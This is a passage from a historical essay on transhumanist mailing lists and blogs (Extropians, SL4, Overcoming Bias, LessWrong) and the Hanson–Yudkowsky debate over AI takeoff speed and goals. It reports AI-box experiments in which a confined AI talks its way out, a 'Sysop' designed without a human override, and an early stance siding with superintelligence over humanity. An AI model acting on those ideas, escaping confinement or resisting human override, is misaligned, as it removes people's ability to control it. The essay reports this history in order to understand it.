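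The institute's FAQ describes extropy-chat as the Extropians list under a new name, then entering its second decade. People may well have kept writing to the list during the gap in its archives. The old list's archive holds about 115,000 messages up to October 2002, and extropy-chat had carried nearly 92,000 by February 2017.

Tymes suggested checking whether the old list's most frequent writers appear in the first month of the new one. He expected that most would. Some people stayed for a very long time. Brent Allsop, the institute's webmaster in 1999, was still arguing about consciousness on extropy-chat in 2017. Keith Henson, who had been on a panel at the first Extro conference in 1994, was writing about tiny robots in a thread with the list's tag in December 2025.

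Even a perfect result on Tymes's test wouldn't show that the list had kept its specialists. Rogers thought most of them had gone quiet by 2002, so the writers who carried over would mainly have been those who remained. Tymes is right that the list survived, but Rogers could still be right that it had lost the people who used to make it worth reading.

The new list had moderators, which Yudkowsky and Assange had been requesting since 2000. The FAQ lists six of them, known together as LATTE. Traffic was about half what it had been in late 2002, and it's impossible to say how much of the drop was due to moderation and how much to people losing interest. If the moderators were mainly stopping quarrels and chatter, some of the drop was an improvement.

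### What extropy-chat discusses now

Superintelligence is still a regular subject, and almost all of one recent exchange could have appeared on the Extropians list in 1996. On 1 December 2025, Prisco (2025) told subscribers in *The elephant in the space mission control room* that artificial superintelligence, not biological humans, would fill the galaxy. John Clark agreed and proposed sending a small self-copying probe to Alpha Centauri at a tenth of the speed of light. There it could build a data centre and load an AI into it. Prisco replied that the AI could then build receivers for human minds beamed from Earth, and that he expected humans and AI to merge in the end.

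Other threads start from the week's news. Clark (2025) reported in *Recursive exponential improvement* that Anthropic had given a new model the programming test it used for job applicants. Clark (2026) described in *A Social Network For AI Agents, although humans are free to observe* a website where AI agents traded tips and one agent called its own forgetfulness "embarrassing". In April, Clark (2026) noted in *Human extinction outlook* that the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario for the arrival of superintelligence, had moved to later dates.

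Brian Atkins complained in 2001 that subscribers were chatting about the headlines instead of thinking about the future. In these threads they can do both, because AI is in the headlines. Tymes thinks the mood has changed because people used to discuss self-improving AI as a hypothesis and now have real examples to look at. Subscribers also still discuss ordinary politics. Clark (2025) started the thread *Gilded Rage* about a book on Elon Musk and the politics of Silicon Valley.

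Most of these threads come from one prolific writer, so they are a poor sample, and nobody has repeated Sandberg's count. Clark also sends many of his posts to three lists at once: extropy-chat, Dai's everything-list, and Extropolis, a newer list he advertises at the bottom of his messages. Members of extropy-chat are evidently still starting smaller lists and announcing them there.

The best-known reunion of the list's old writers was an online video debate among More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky in January 2026. The reviewer for Mindplex felt that he was watching the same people discuss the same issues as on the Extropians list 25 years earlier.

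### How far the two declines were connected

The institute's decline can't have started the list's decline, because May and Metzger had left by early 1994, before the institute held its first conference. The list also didn't fade as soon as the institute did. It was near its busiest in June 2001, when Extro 5 took place, and most of the later fall in traffic came before the institute closed. Extropy-chat's average traffic was about a quarter lower in the three years after Vita-More's announcement than before it. The closure may have contributed to that drop, but the list had already lost far more traffic between 2002 and 2003.

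There is better evidence that the institute and the list declined for the same reason. Both depended on unpaid work by the same small group, whose careers were taking up more of their time. More and Burch had to rule on arguments about guns between long days at work, and More was also organising the conferences. Bradbury had given up on the list's emails by 2001 but was on the institute's board about two years later, so he, at least, thought the institute was worth his time for longer than the list was.

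The institute's weakness made the list's problems harder to fix. Max More had wanted focused forums since 1998 but couldn't find enough people to run them, and the team of moderators seems to have arrived only with the new list, after many of the specialists had left. But a list needs much less than an institute to keep running. Extropy-chat could continue without conferences, paying members or a mission to complete, as long as it had a server and some people willing to look after it.

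## The move from mailing lists to blogs

On 20 November 2006, about six months after the Extropy Institute announced its closure, Robin Hanson opened a blog called Overcoming Bias, about why people believe false things and how they could do so less often. Three days later, another blogger's post about it, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), named Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, Yudkowsky and Peter McCluskey among the contributors. The first four had written for the Extropians list.

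These four also wrote most of the early posts. LessWrong's wiki page *Overcoming Bias* lists 48 posts up to 14 December, including 24 by Hanson, nine by Finney, five by Yudkowsky and two by Bostrom. Sandberg was on an early list of 21 contributors, according to Timelines.

None of the 48 post titles from the first month of Overcoming Bias mentions AI. In the opening post, Hanson allowed other topics only as far as they illustrated important biases. The posts that came closest to superintelligence were "Alas Amateur Futurism" and "Biases of Science Fiction". The people who had argued about superintelligence on the mailing list were now writing on the blog, but they didn't continue that argument there at first.

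Hanson preferred to call Overcoming Bias a forum. Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com* quotes him as saying that authors on a blog write mainly for other people, while those on a forum mainly talk to each other and don't mind if others listen or join in. His description of a forum also fits the Extropians list at its best, and he had been on that list since 1991. On his home page, Hanson wrote that he wanted something better than mailing-list conversations converted to web pages. He imagined two people with opposing views each keeping a page on the same issue and revising it until neither could improve their reply to the other.

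### Why Yudkowsky turned to essays

Yudkowsky brought superintelligence to the blog indirectly. According to LessWrong's own history, he was often frustrated on SL4 because people couldn't think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. He then largely stopped posting to the list to work on AI safety directly. When that work went more slowly than he had hoped, he decided to first teach other people the reasoning skills they would need to help with the research.

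This account is unsigned, and it dates SL4 to about 2001, a year too late, so its chronology may not be exact. But it fits what Yudkowsky did next. SL4's members were already comfortable with the idea of superintelligence, but he apparently came to think that this wasn't enough.

Yudkowsky published an essay on reasoning nearly every day from August 2007 to May 2009. He suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster, and in *Overcoming Bias* he called it a "smashing success". The blog was getting around 250,000 page views a month.

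### What a blog did differently

Hanson let nearly anyone comment but chose who could post. Applicants had to send him a link to a thoughtful essay they had written on the subject. This was very close to More's plan for NodeNet, except that Hanson had only one forum to run and was willing to edit it himself.

Blog authors also set the subject of each discussion, and comments appeared below the essay. On the Extropians list, anyone could turn a thread towards guns, and every subscriber received the messages under the old subject line. Commenters on Overcoming Bias could still bring up guns, but people who only wanted to read the essays didn't have to see those comments.

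The blog's later comment rules, on Overcoming Bias' *About* page, would have looked familiar to an Extropian. Hanson asked for comments of under 500 words that quoted sparingly. As a rule of thumb, nobody's name should appear more than twice among the ten latest comments, and never four times. This was a better limit than the Extropians' eight posts a day because it adjusted to the traffic, keeping a commenter who followed it to about a fifth of the conversation at most.

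Blog comments were still uneven in quality. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote about doing science online, found some great comments on Hanson's posts but also "a lot of noise". In *Five problems with doing research in the open*, he complained that online conversations often connect experts with people who are rude and uninformed. The Extropians' specialists had made much the same complaint, and blogs mainly made such people easier to ignore.

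Blog readers also didn't have to subscribe. Stross, who lost track of the Extropians' threads whenever he was away for a few days, could have read an Overcoming Bias essay a month late and still followed it.

Even so, a blog could publish more than its readers could keep up with. When Yudkowsky asked readers in November 2008 what should happen to the site, many welcomed the prospect of fewer posts. One regularly had to set aside time to catch up. Another had spent two weeks of free time reading the archives straight through and couldn't understand why others hadn't. Probably no one would have read the Extropians list's archives that way.

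Every essay had a lasting web address. List messages had addresses too, but the Extropians' archives had gaps and didn't show up in search engines for years. When Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site in 2009, he made the old addresses redirect to the new ones.

He needed the addresses to last because his essays were full of links to one another. He described the essays as "heavily interdependent" and provided a graph of which relied on which. Linking was probably the most important change for arguments about superintelligence, which take a lot of background to follow. The rules against debating the basics on the Extropians list and SL4 had saved time but left doubters without an answer. A blogger could explain a basic point once and link to the explanation whenever somebody raised it again.

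Following the debate on blogs took a lot of background reading. One reader who answered Yudkowsky in 2008 had read perhaps 60 per cent of the posts and wanted a table of contents to help study them. Someone who disagreed with the latest essay might also be told to read a dozen earlier ones first, much like being told that the basics were not up for debate on the list.

### LessWrong and voting

The weakness of Overcoming Bias was that it depended on two people. By November 2008 Hanson planned to cut back after a debate with Yudkowsky about how AI would improve itself, and Yudkowsky was behind on other work. In *Whither OB?*, Yudkowsky gave three options:

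- find about seven authors who could each write one good post a week;
- let anyone post, with readers voting and editors promoting the best posts to a front page;
- close the blog to new posts and keep the archive online.

Yudkowsky preferred to keep the blog going with fewer posts and start a community site beside it. A reader, Kai Chang, had written the blog's most popular post so far, about a professor who put one false statement into every lecture. Yudkowsky thought readmight have more posts like it to offer, but neither he nor Hanson had time to check every submission. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that hosted the blog, and the Singularity Institute had both offered to pay for software.

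Many readers doubted that voting would work. One had never seen an automated system that didn't end in mob rule, and recommended human moderators like MetaFilter's. Another imagined a member posting that the remedy for bias was to read the Bible, then getting all his friends to vote for the post. Brian Atkins had made a similar objection to Javien's ratings in 2001. A third reader pointed out that users of Hacker News, a technology site, had agreed to ban stories about the election, and concluded that people should vote on rules and leave moderators to enforce them.

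Yudkowsky went ahead with the new site, LessWrong. Its address, lesswrong.com, was registered on 10 December 2008, and a test version built from Reddit's code opened on 26 February 2009. Ordinary members could post from 5 March. The site started with Yudkowsky's old essays, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

In April Yudkowsky explained to the new members why they should use their votes. His essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* describes how a good community decays. A fool joins, and the regulars feel obliged to correct him. The community becomes less fun and attracts fewer good newcomers. Then another fool joins, and the members with the highest standards and "the best opportunities elsewhere" start to leave.

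Yudkowsky wrote that he had seen "rationalist communities" die because they trusted their moderators too little. He didn't name them, but the Extropians list would fit that description. He thought a moderator who waits to be certain has waited far too long, as Burch arguably did over the gun ban.

Voting let LessWrong's readers do some of the moderation. Their votes could move a bad comment down without anyone volunteering as moderator, and no single person had to take the blame. Members voted on the same site where they read and wrote, whereas Javien's ratings had been on a separate forum.

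People did abuse the system, but by voting others down rather than voting their friends up. In July 2014 LessWrong's moderators banned a user for harassing people by mass-downvoting their comments, and in December 2016 the site temporarily disabled downvotes.

### The end of SL4

LessWrong recruited some of its first users from SL4. Two years later, in March 2011, Gwern Branwen, who belonged to both, suggested formally closing SL4. He saw no shame in this, and said somebody could copy the archive and turn off the mailing software. Other members' response was mixed and muted, which largely supported his case for closing the list.

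Branwen then compared SL4's activity with that of extropy-chat, Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the discussions of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4. That ratio reflects SL4's inactivity as much as LessWrong's size, since a site with about 140 messages a day would be a thousand times as active as a list with one a week. Branwen said he would unsubscribe after another month, and he did. He reported that only spam had arrived after his last email.

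That October, Jeff Kaufman's *Online Community Aging* (2011) graphed monthly posts to SL4 and three other declining mailing lists. All four still had some discussion, but much less than before. Kaufman thought mailing lists died slowly because messages keep arriving in the inboxes of people who have stopped reading, so an interesting one can still start a conversation. But people usually made their interesting posts elsewhere. He added that a declining list might end with a discussion of whether to close it, as SL4 nearly had.

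When Branwen told LessWrong about his proposal, one reader said he had commented on Overcoming Bias instead of posting to SL4 because of a "trivial inconvenience", the need to subscribe. He was already a member and hadn't minded subscribing, but he expected that many of his potential readers would.

Branwen had other complaints, mainly about the repetition and the lack of links and moderation. The lack of moderation is surprising, because Yudkowsky had held the list up to the Extropians as a model of moderation in 2002. Perhaps the moderators had lost interest by the time Branwen was reading it, or perhaps they were better at stopping political arguments than repetition.

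In another conversation, a LessWrong member called SL4's discussions significantly worse than LessWrong's, with more bad comments and fewer good contributors. He admitted that he hadn't allowed for the difference in topics. Someone else credited LessWrong's voting system, which hid poor comments and showed people what others thought of theirs. Neither had measured anything, and LessWrong users were likely to favor their own site.

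Some of them also remembered SL4 fondly. One recalled several interesting exchanges there between Wei Dai and Yudkowsky. Justin Corwin had reported on his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. Branwen agreed that there had been a lot of good discussion before Overcoming Bias started. If they remembered the order correctly, the blog explains SL4's decline much better than it explains the decline of the Extropians list.

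Extropy-chat stayed active for years after SL4 had fallen almost silent. SL4 had only one subject, and once people could discuss it more easily elsewhere, they had little reason to stay. People on extropy-chat still had many other subjects to talk about.

SL4's archive became harder to use than the blogs that replaced it. Dai wanted to import it into Google Groups in 2011, but his own copy began only in 2002, and Yudkowsky hadn't answered when Dai asked for the original files a few years earlier. In *SL4 in more legible format*, Ngo (2021) offered to pay someone to put the whole archive into a single file. One person who replied had started downloading it message by message.

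### Whether blogs drew the debate away

Blogs came too late to have caused the decline of the Extropians list. Rogers left more than four years before Hanson's first post, and traffic had halved three years before it. Extropy-chat did become quieter after 2006, but the institute's closure may explain some of that.

Blogs do much more to explain why the debate never returned. Hanson, Finney, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky would have made a very good core group of the kind Goertzel had hoped for, but from 2006 they were contributing to a blog. Anyone who wanted to write seriously about superintelligence could find more readers and much less chatter there.

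Other mailing lists were losing people to the web. Weeks (2002) told a list for owners of the SE-R, a Nissan car, in August that many of its knowledgeable members now posted only on web forums and other lists, and that answers to questions were often just links to a forum. He would rather close the list cleanly than let it "meander into irrelevancy". In *Wither Mailing Lists?*, the founder of a list for liberal Jews, begun in 1991, reported that there had been no real discussion since April 2008.

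With Kaufman's four, that makes six declining lists, including SL4. They aren't a fair sample, since people rarely write about a list that is doing well. But they show that a list could lose its experienced members without any quarrel over guns or libertarianism. Weeks's case shows that this was already happening in 2002, when Rogers left the Extropians, although Rogers didn't mention a website he preferred.

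LessWrong eventually declined too. At its peak, between 2011 and 2013, it had more than 15,000 page views a day, nearly twice as many as Overcoming Bias had when Yudkowsky wrote there. Around 2013 many of its core members stopped posting. Some were busy with other projects, some now saw one another in person in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some of the best-known writers had left for their own blogs. By 2016 the site was far less active, and some members had begun trying to revive it.

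## The debate over how fast AI would improve and what it would want

Hanson and Yudkowsky began disagreeing about superintelligence on the Extropians list and continued on Overcoming Bias. They argued about how quickly an AI could improve itself, which would also affect how much time people had to correct its goals. Their positions on speed changed little between 1998 and 2008, but Yudkowsky reversed his opinion about what goals an AI would have.

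### Vinge's singularity in September 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he tried to fix this by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks from 6 September anyone could join in on the Extropians list.

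In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that machines might transform the world beyond recognition within a billion years. Vinge thought they were likely to do so within a few years of becoming superhuman.

Vinge noted that natural selection tests every design in the real world, while people can imagine the results of an action first and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines would run such simulations faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

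Finney replied that there might be a threshold computers hadn't reached yet. His message is one of fifteen that Hanson kept in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Finney expected the world's computers to overtake its brains in total power within a few decades, and eventually exceed them by a factor of millions. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, progress might speed up by a similar factor. Hanson answered that even if computing power dominated the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would be astonishing by 1998 standards, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge.

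Hanson explains his scepticism in his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He argues that when workers become smarter or faster, some goods become cheaper to make and the economy gets bigger, but this happens once and doesn't mean the economy will grow faster every year from then on.

More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that even a brilliant machine would need money, experiments and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He allowed an exception if advanced nanotechnology and robots came first. More's argument is mostly about what happens after superintelligence exists, so he could be right even if an AI could improve itself overnight.

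Chislenko doubted that speed alone would achieve much. If programmers could imitate the mind of a small insect, computers a million times more powerful would only give them "a lot of very fast insects".

When Vinge joined the discussion, he rated a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage very complex software. He gave odds but no argument for them, and Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle"), complaining that Vinge wouldn't defend his dramatic opinions about timing. Yudkowsky was eager to defend his own opinions on the subject.

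### Whether people could understand posthumans

Vinge had also claimed that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Finney examined this comparison using insects, which don't understand anything in the human sense but have instincts that contain a rough model of the world. He thought this model worked reasonably well for dealing with people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. By analogy, we might correctly predict simple things about posthumans without being able to follow their thoughts.

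Finney's argument is good but less reassuring than it seems, because a cockroach that reliably runs from footsteps still can't anticipate insecticide.

Hanson thought the goldfish comparison was wrong because goldfish can't think abstractly, whereas people have a general language in which someone could explain almost any idea to them. Damien Sullivan agreed, comparing the gap between humans and superior minds to that between an old computer and a new one with more memory. By the time the open discussion began, Vinge had softened "unknowable" to "qualitatively less understandable", which Hanson found hard to object to.

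Bostrom suggested that we could predict a superintelligence's behaviour from its values, which its creators would choose unless they made a serious mistake. It would then arrange the world to suit those values. He warned against assuming that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and adopt a worthier purpose. It might just as well want to turn all the matter in the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a superintelligence with that goal.

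The park bench example closely resembles the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical machine that destroys humanity because it can use people's atoms to make paperclips. Bostrom later made the paperclip example famous, but at the reunion debate in January 2026 both Sandberg and Yudkowsky said they might have invented it, according to Mindplex.

### Whether an AI could keep improving itself

In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky gave a short argument for runaway growth. Computers double in speed about every two years. Suppose computers as capable as people take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years, but then they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, their speed would become infinite after four years.

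On 18 September Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but he attacked its main assumption, that twice as much thinking halves the time each doubling takes. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without any such effect on computer hardware. He also did not expect that doubling the number of hardware researchers the following year would halve the time.

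Yudkowsky, who had turned nineteen the week before according to the birth date in Timelines, replied that the scenario was only an illustration. He said it wasn't plausible as a forecast because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought. He thought he could build a superhuman AI within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

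Sullivan pointed out that the loop already existed, because engineers were using each generation of chips to design the next. He expected progress to remain exponential but saw no reason for it to become explosive.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where improvements in AI come from. Yudkowsky thought the field's history was a few breakthroughs among a great many failures. One of his examples was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. Hanson objected in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that half a dozen big insights would fit on one page, and that reading it plainly wouldn't make someone nearly as good at programming AI as the experts. Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that progress now required huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge, and was collecting them in a project called CYC.

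Yudkowsky answered the same day, citing new biology research that questioned whether evolution works mainly through tiny mutations. Hanson had already conceded that human history contained sudden breakthroughs, but he thought they had changed growth rates rather than causing sudden jumps in quantity. For example, the population of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans whose rise Yudkowsky had mentioned, didn't increase a hundredfold in a few years.

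The best exchange came a week after the official discussion ended. Hanson imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which would either fail or make it 10 per cent better. As the AI improves, it can test and carry out ideas faster. But it will try the easiest and most promising ones first, so it will have to test more and more ideas to find one that works. Hanson asked why its abilities should grow faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

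Yudkowsky wrote that this was "the kind of argument I wanted to hear". He agreed that while the AI's intelligence stayed at one level, progress would level off as Hanson described. But he thought the levels themselves were what mattered, and compared them to the rungs of a ladder. Each rung lengthens the climber's arms. If they can then reach the next rung, the climber continues. Otherwise the climber hangs there until a human programmer boosts it.

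Four days later, Yudkowsky posted an earlier reply that he had accidentally sent only to Hanson. In it, he put the argument into equations. If y is the level of technology and y′ is its rate of increase, then y′ = y gives ordinary exponential growth. He thought y′ = eʸ was more realistic if technology also makes the researchers more intelligent. Under that equation, y reaches infinity in a finite time. He added that for any reasonable equation of this kind, the curve would be "either flat or sharp".

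That last claim was too strong. If y′ = √y, for example, technology keeps improving forever, but at a steadily falling percentage rate. Whether the rate rises or falls depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one compared with how much harder the next one is. The equations made this question clear, but answering it required measurements that neither man had.

### As fast as possible

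When Yudkowsky announced the Singularitarian list in April 1999, he wanted to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". He had been recommending haste for years. In *Interim purpose* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he forwarded to the Extropians an objection from a reader, Tim Freeman, who didn't think reaching the Singularity as soon as possible should be the goal.

One reason to build AI quickly was safety. In March 1999, den Otter quoted Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence around 2020, at least five years too late to help. A year later, in another exchange with den Otter, Yudkowsky accepted that AI might well wipe people out. But he argued that people would have to face that danger eventually, and that facing it sooner would leave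 less time for something else to kill them first.

His other reason was moral. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what is truly good, and more likely to act on it. He concluded that creating one was the most useful thing anyone could do in the meantime. If it came to a choice between humanity and the superintelligences, he warned, "I'm with Them".

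He therefore opposed giving an AI fixed goals. A machine ordered to serve humans might reinterpret "serve" or "humans" in a horrible way. If it had only goals it could justify by reasoning, he thought, it would lose those goals when the reasoning failed, and stop. He admitted that all this assumed moral questions have true answers, and wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if they don't.

Yudkowsky put serving the ultimate good first, but he wasn't quite indifferent to human beings. In *Dreams of Transcendence* (1999), he hoped this good would turn out to include endless growth for every person.

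By March 2000 Yudkowsky was less certain. In a long argument with den Otter, he called an AI's motives "a coinflip" and wrote that nobody could force goals on a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its code. He still believed that, above some level of intelligence, a mind could see which moral decisions were objectively correct. He would give the AI some suggestions to fall back on if it found no such truths. It would run a "Sysop", an all-powerful caretaker that would share out resources and stop people from harming one another.

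Den Otter wanted people to upload themselves first so that they wouldn't be at a machine's mercy, and asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered letting the programmers override it, but decided that the anxiety this would cause was a bigger problem than having no override. The programmers would "just have to get it right the first time". He had also considered having the AI pause before it could discover any moral truth, so that uploaded humans could first enjoy about two million years of subjective time. He doubted that the AI would agree to wait, because it would want to become intelligent enough to know whether waiting was right.

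### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to carry out his plan. The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, and he added a note to the document saying that this had made much of the plan obsolete. The institute might not need to start the AI industry he had planned, and it no longer intended to develop its AI as open source. Its official purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

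So the institute set out to build the machine rather than warn people about it. But to make it "Friendly", its designers had to think about its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) discussed what kind of mental design would make an AI benevolent, how its psychology might differ from a human's, and which of those differences its designers could control. He published it on 15 June 2001, the day Extro 5 opened.

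At that stage he treated Friendliness as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, which he posted on Overcoming Bias in September 2008, he recalled that he had still been unsure whether a superintelligence could spend its existence making paperclips. He had thought that if it was intelligent enough, it might see that this was pointless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science fiction story he was writing, apparently in 2002 or soon after. The story involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without thinking. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and this effect gave him a third example. All three pushed the future towards a small set of possible outcomes, and he called anything that did this an "optimization process".

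"Wanting" now seemed to him a misleading word for what an AI does. It uses a model to predict the results of its actions, ranks those results by a rule, and takes the actions that lead to the highest-ranked ones. Nothing in this process makes it notice that the ranking is bad, so if the ranking favours paperclips, greater intelligence will only produce more paperclips.

He later concluded that his 1997 design would have exterminated humanity for no purpose. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He was appalled that he had missed this for six years.

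Yudkowsky warned that he might have the order of events or the year wrong. A commenter on the post, who had evidently known his work at the time, thought the change had mostly happened about a year earlier and remembered being very relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. The messages from 2000 also suggest that the change was gradual, since that September he had already told the Extropians that a machine might use people for spare parts.

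In 1998, Bostrom gave Yudkowsky and everyone else in the discussion the essential argument when he wrote that intelligence alone wouldn't lead a machine to a worthy goal. But Bostrom thought the creators' values would prevail unless the creators made a serious mistake, while Yudkowsky came to believe that such a mistake was very easy to make.

Another commenter, Roko, objected that not every mind ranks outcomes this way. He said that his own didn't, and that he had seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves end up doing so. His objection weakens the step from "a machine could have any goal" to "a machine will pursue one goal without limit", though it doesn't support the idea that intelligence leads to goodness.

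### Friendly AI on SL4

SL4's members spent a lot of time debating whether advanced AI would be safe or dangerous without special precautions. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former member's memoir, says that he eventually convinced its author but that some people remain unconvinced. Yudkowsky ran several AI-box experiments between 2002 and 2005 to show that confining a superintelligence might not keep people safe.

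If an AI would pursue any goal its programmers gave it, they had to decide which goal to give. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on the wishes they would share. He no longer trusted an AI to discover what is good independently of people, but he still didn't want its programmers to give it their own values.

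An obvious difficulty with the proposal is that people might still disagree after all that reflection. Yudkowsky didn't regard the text as final. He joked that he planned to have an unexpected insight in late June that would make it obsolete, then added that the insight had taken two days.

### The debate of 2008

In a 2008 magazine article on the economics of the singularity, Hanson wrote that he expected a bigger break with the past than the farming and industrial revolutions. He then explained on Overcoming Bias that the published wording was too bold, and that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" come and might be "just as dramatic". But under one of his growth models, the economy could eventually double about every two weeks. He and Yudkowsky both thought that machines could bring extremely fast change, but they disagreed about whether it would begin in one place.

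Hanson opened his side of the November debate with a business proposal. In *Fund UberTool?*, he pointed out that tools help make other tools, sometimes in a circle. Occasionally a group of tools improves especially quickly this way, but such "storms" usually end soon. He wrote that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

He then asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists. A company called UberTool says it has found a set of tools that are exceptionally good at improving one another. It plans to keep the best versions to itself, improve them in private, and then emerge with costs so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade them that this had even a tiny chance of working.

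Most investors would laugh at a company that planned to overtake the world, and Hanson thought a lone AI project with the same plan deserved the same scepticism. Companies get most of their tools and ideas from elsewhere, so an AI that worked in secret would have to beat the combined progress of everyone who was still trading and copying. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's team invented a great deal, but it didn't take over the computer industry.

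Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools hadn't improved Engelbart's brain, which was the most important part of the process. People had invented writing, science and computers with brains of essentially the same design. He argued that an AI could redesign the part of itself that did the inventing, then use the improved version to redesign it again. He therefore thought economic history was a poor guide to how fast an AI would improve, and that it might go from unimpressive to unstoppable in weeks or even hours.

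How much the machine's goals mattered also depended on which side was right. If one AI could outgrow the rest of the world, its goals would decide everyone's future, and a single mistake by its programmers could be fatal. In Hanson's version, many machines and people with different goals would have to trade with one another and obey laws. The machines might still treat humans badly, but no single programmer's error would decide everyone's future.

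Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could easily dismiss the other's argument. All of recorded history supported Hanson, but it contained no example of a mind that could rewrite itself. Yudkowsky had a plausible reason to expect something new, but he had no way to calculate how far an AI would improve before it got stuck.

Most of this repeated the arguments of 1998. Hanson still expected many small improvements, cited Lenat's CYC, and thought history showed changes in growth rates. Yudkowsky still relied on the feedback from an AI's own improvements. The main new element was the focus on whether one project could leave everyone else behind, which is much easier to argue about than a "singularity" that everyone defined differently. Yudkowsky had also replaced his old faith in the machine's moral judgement with the theory of optimization, which made the outcome matter considerably more.

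The move to a blog also had drawbacks. The 1998 discussion had thirteen commentators, including physicists and novelists, while in 2008 two people wrote nearly all the main posts. Finney's question about what we could understand of posthumans was no longer central to the argument. Neither was More's point that slow institutions might hold up a superintelligence, although it would have been just as relevant to a hard takeoff as it was ten years earlier. The equations had largely disappeared too.

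Five years later, Yudkowsky returned to the mathematics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked what return an AI gets from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He wanted each side to draw the curve it expected and say which historical observations would prove the other side's assumptions wrong. Hanson had asked him for something close to this in September 1998.

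### Where the arguments stand in 2025 and 2026

Critics still focus on those returns. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a June 2022 essay, says it was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters hadn't yet addressed many of the possible objections. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for runaway self-improvement still depends on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't adequately supported. Thorstad mainly targets academic versions of the argument by Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, but the objection is recognisably Hanson's.

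AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so the debate no longer has to rely on EURISKO and Engelbart for examples. This is a real version of Yudkowsky's loop, though people still take part in it. Faster progress wouldn't by itself prove him right, because companies are also spending far more on computers and researchers. The test is still the one Hanson proposed, which is whether AI's abilities grow faster than the remaining problems get harder.

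Neither man's 1998 picture of AI has held up very well. Yudkowsky expected a small program that would understand and rewrite its own code, while Hanson pointed to Lenat's years of collecting facts. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text by fairly general methods, so they owe something both to a few big insights and to a vast number of small pieces of knowledge. Several companies have also stayed close to the front of the field, as Hanson would have expected, but that could change if one of them automated its research well before the others.

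Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic about these models' goals because of the way they learn. At the January 2026 debate, he argued that nobody can properly inspect how they work. He now considers Friendly AI a failed project. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, who became executive director of the former Singularity Institute in 2015. They mean the title literally for superintelligence made with anything like today's methods.

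The other Extropians at the debate mostly disagreed with Yudkowsky. Some thought language models were only tools for building a later kind of AI, which might reason in a way people could follow. Others preferred several imperfect layers of protection to his demand for a method that works the first time. Max More emphasised the danger of not building advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and such AI might help. Mindplex's reviewer, who sides with the transhumanists, added that people are black boxes to one another too.

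In 2000, Yudkowsky had also warned against delay, telling den Otter that even someone who didn't care about the 150,000 people dying every day could still be hit by a truck. Yudkowsky now wants a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would consider it a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

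## Anthropic reasoning, the simulation argument and existential risk

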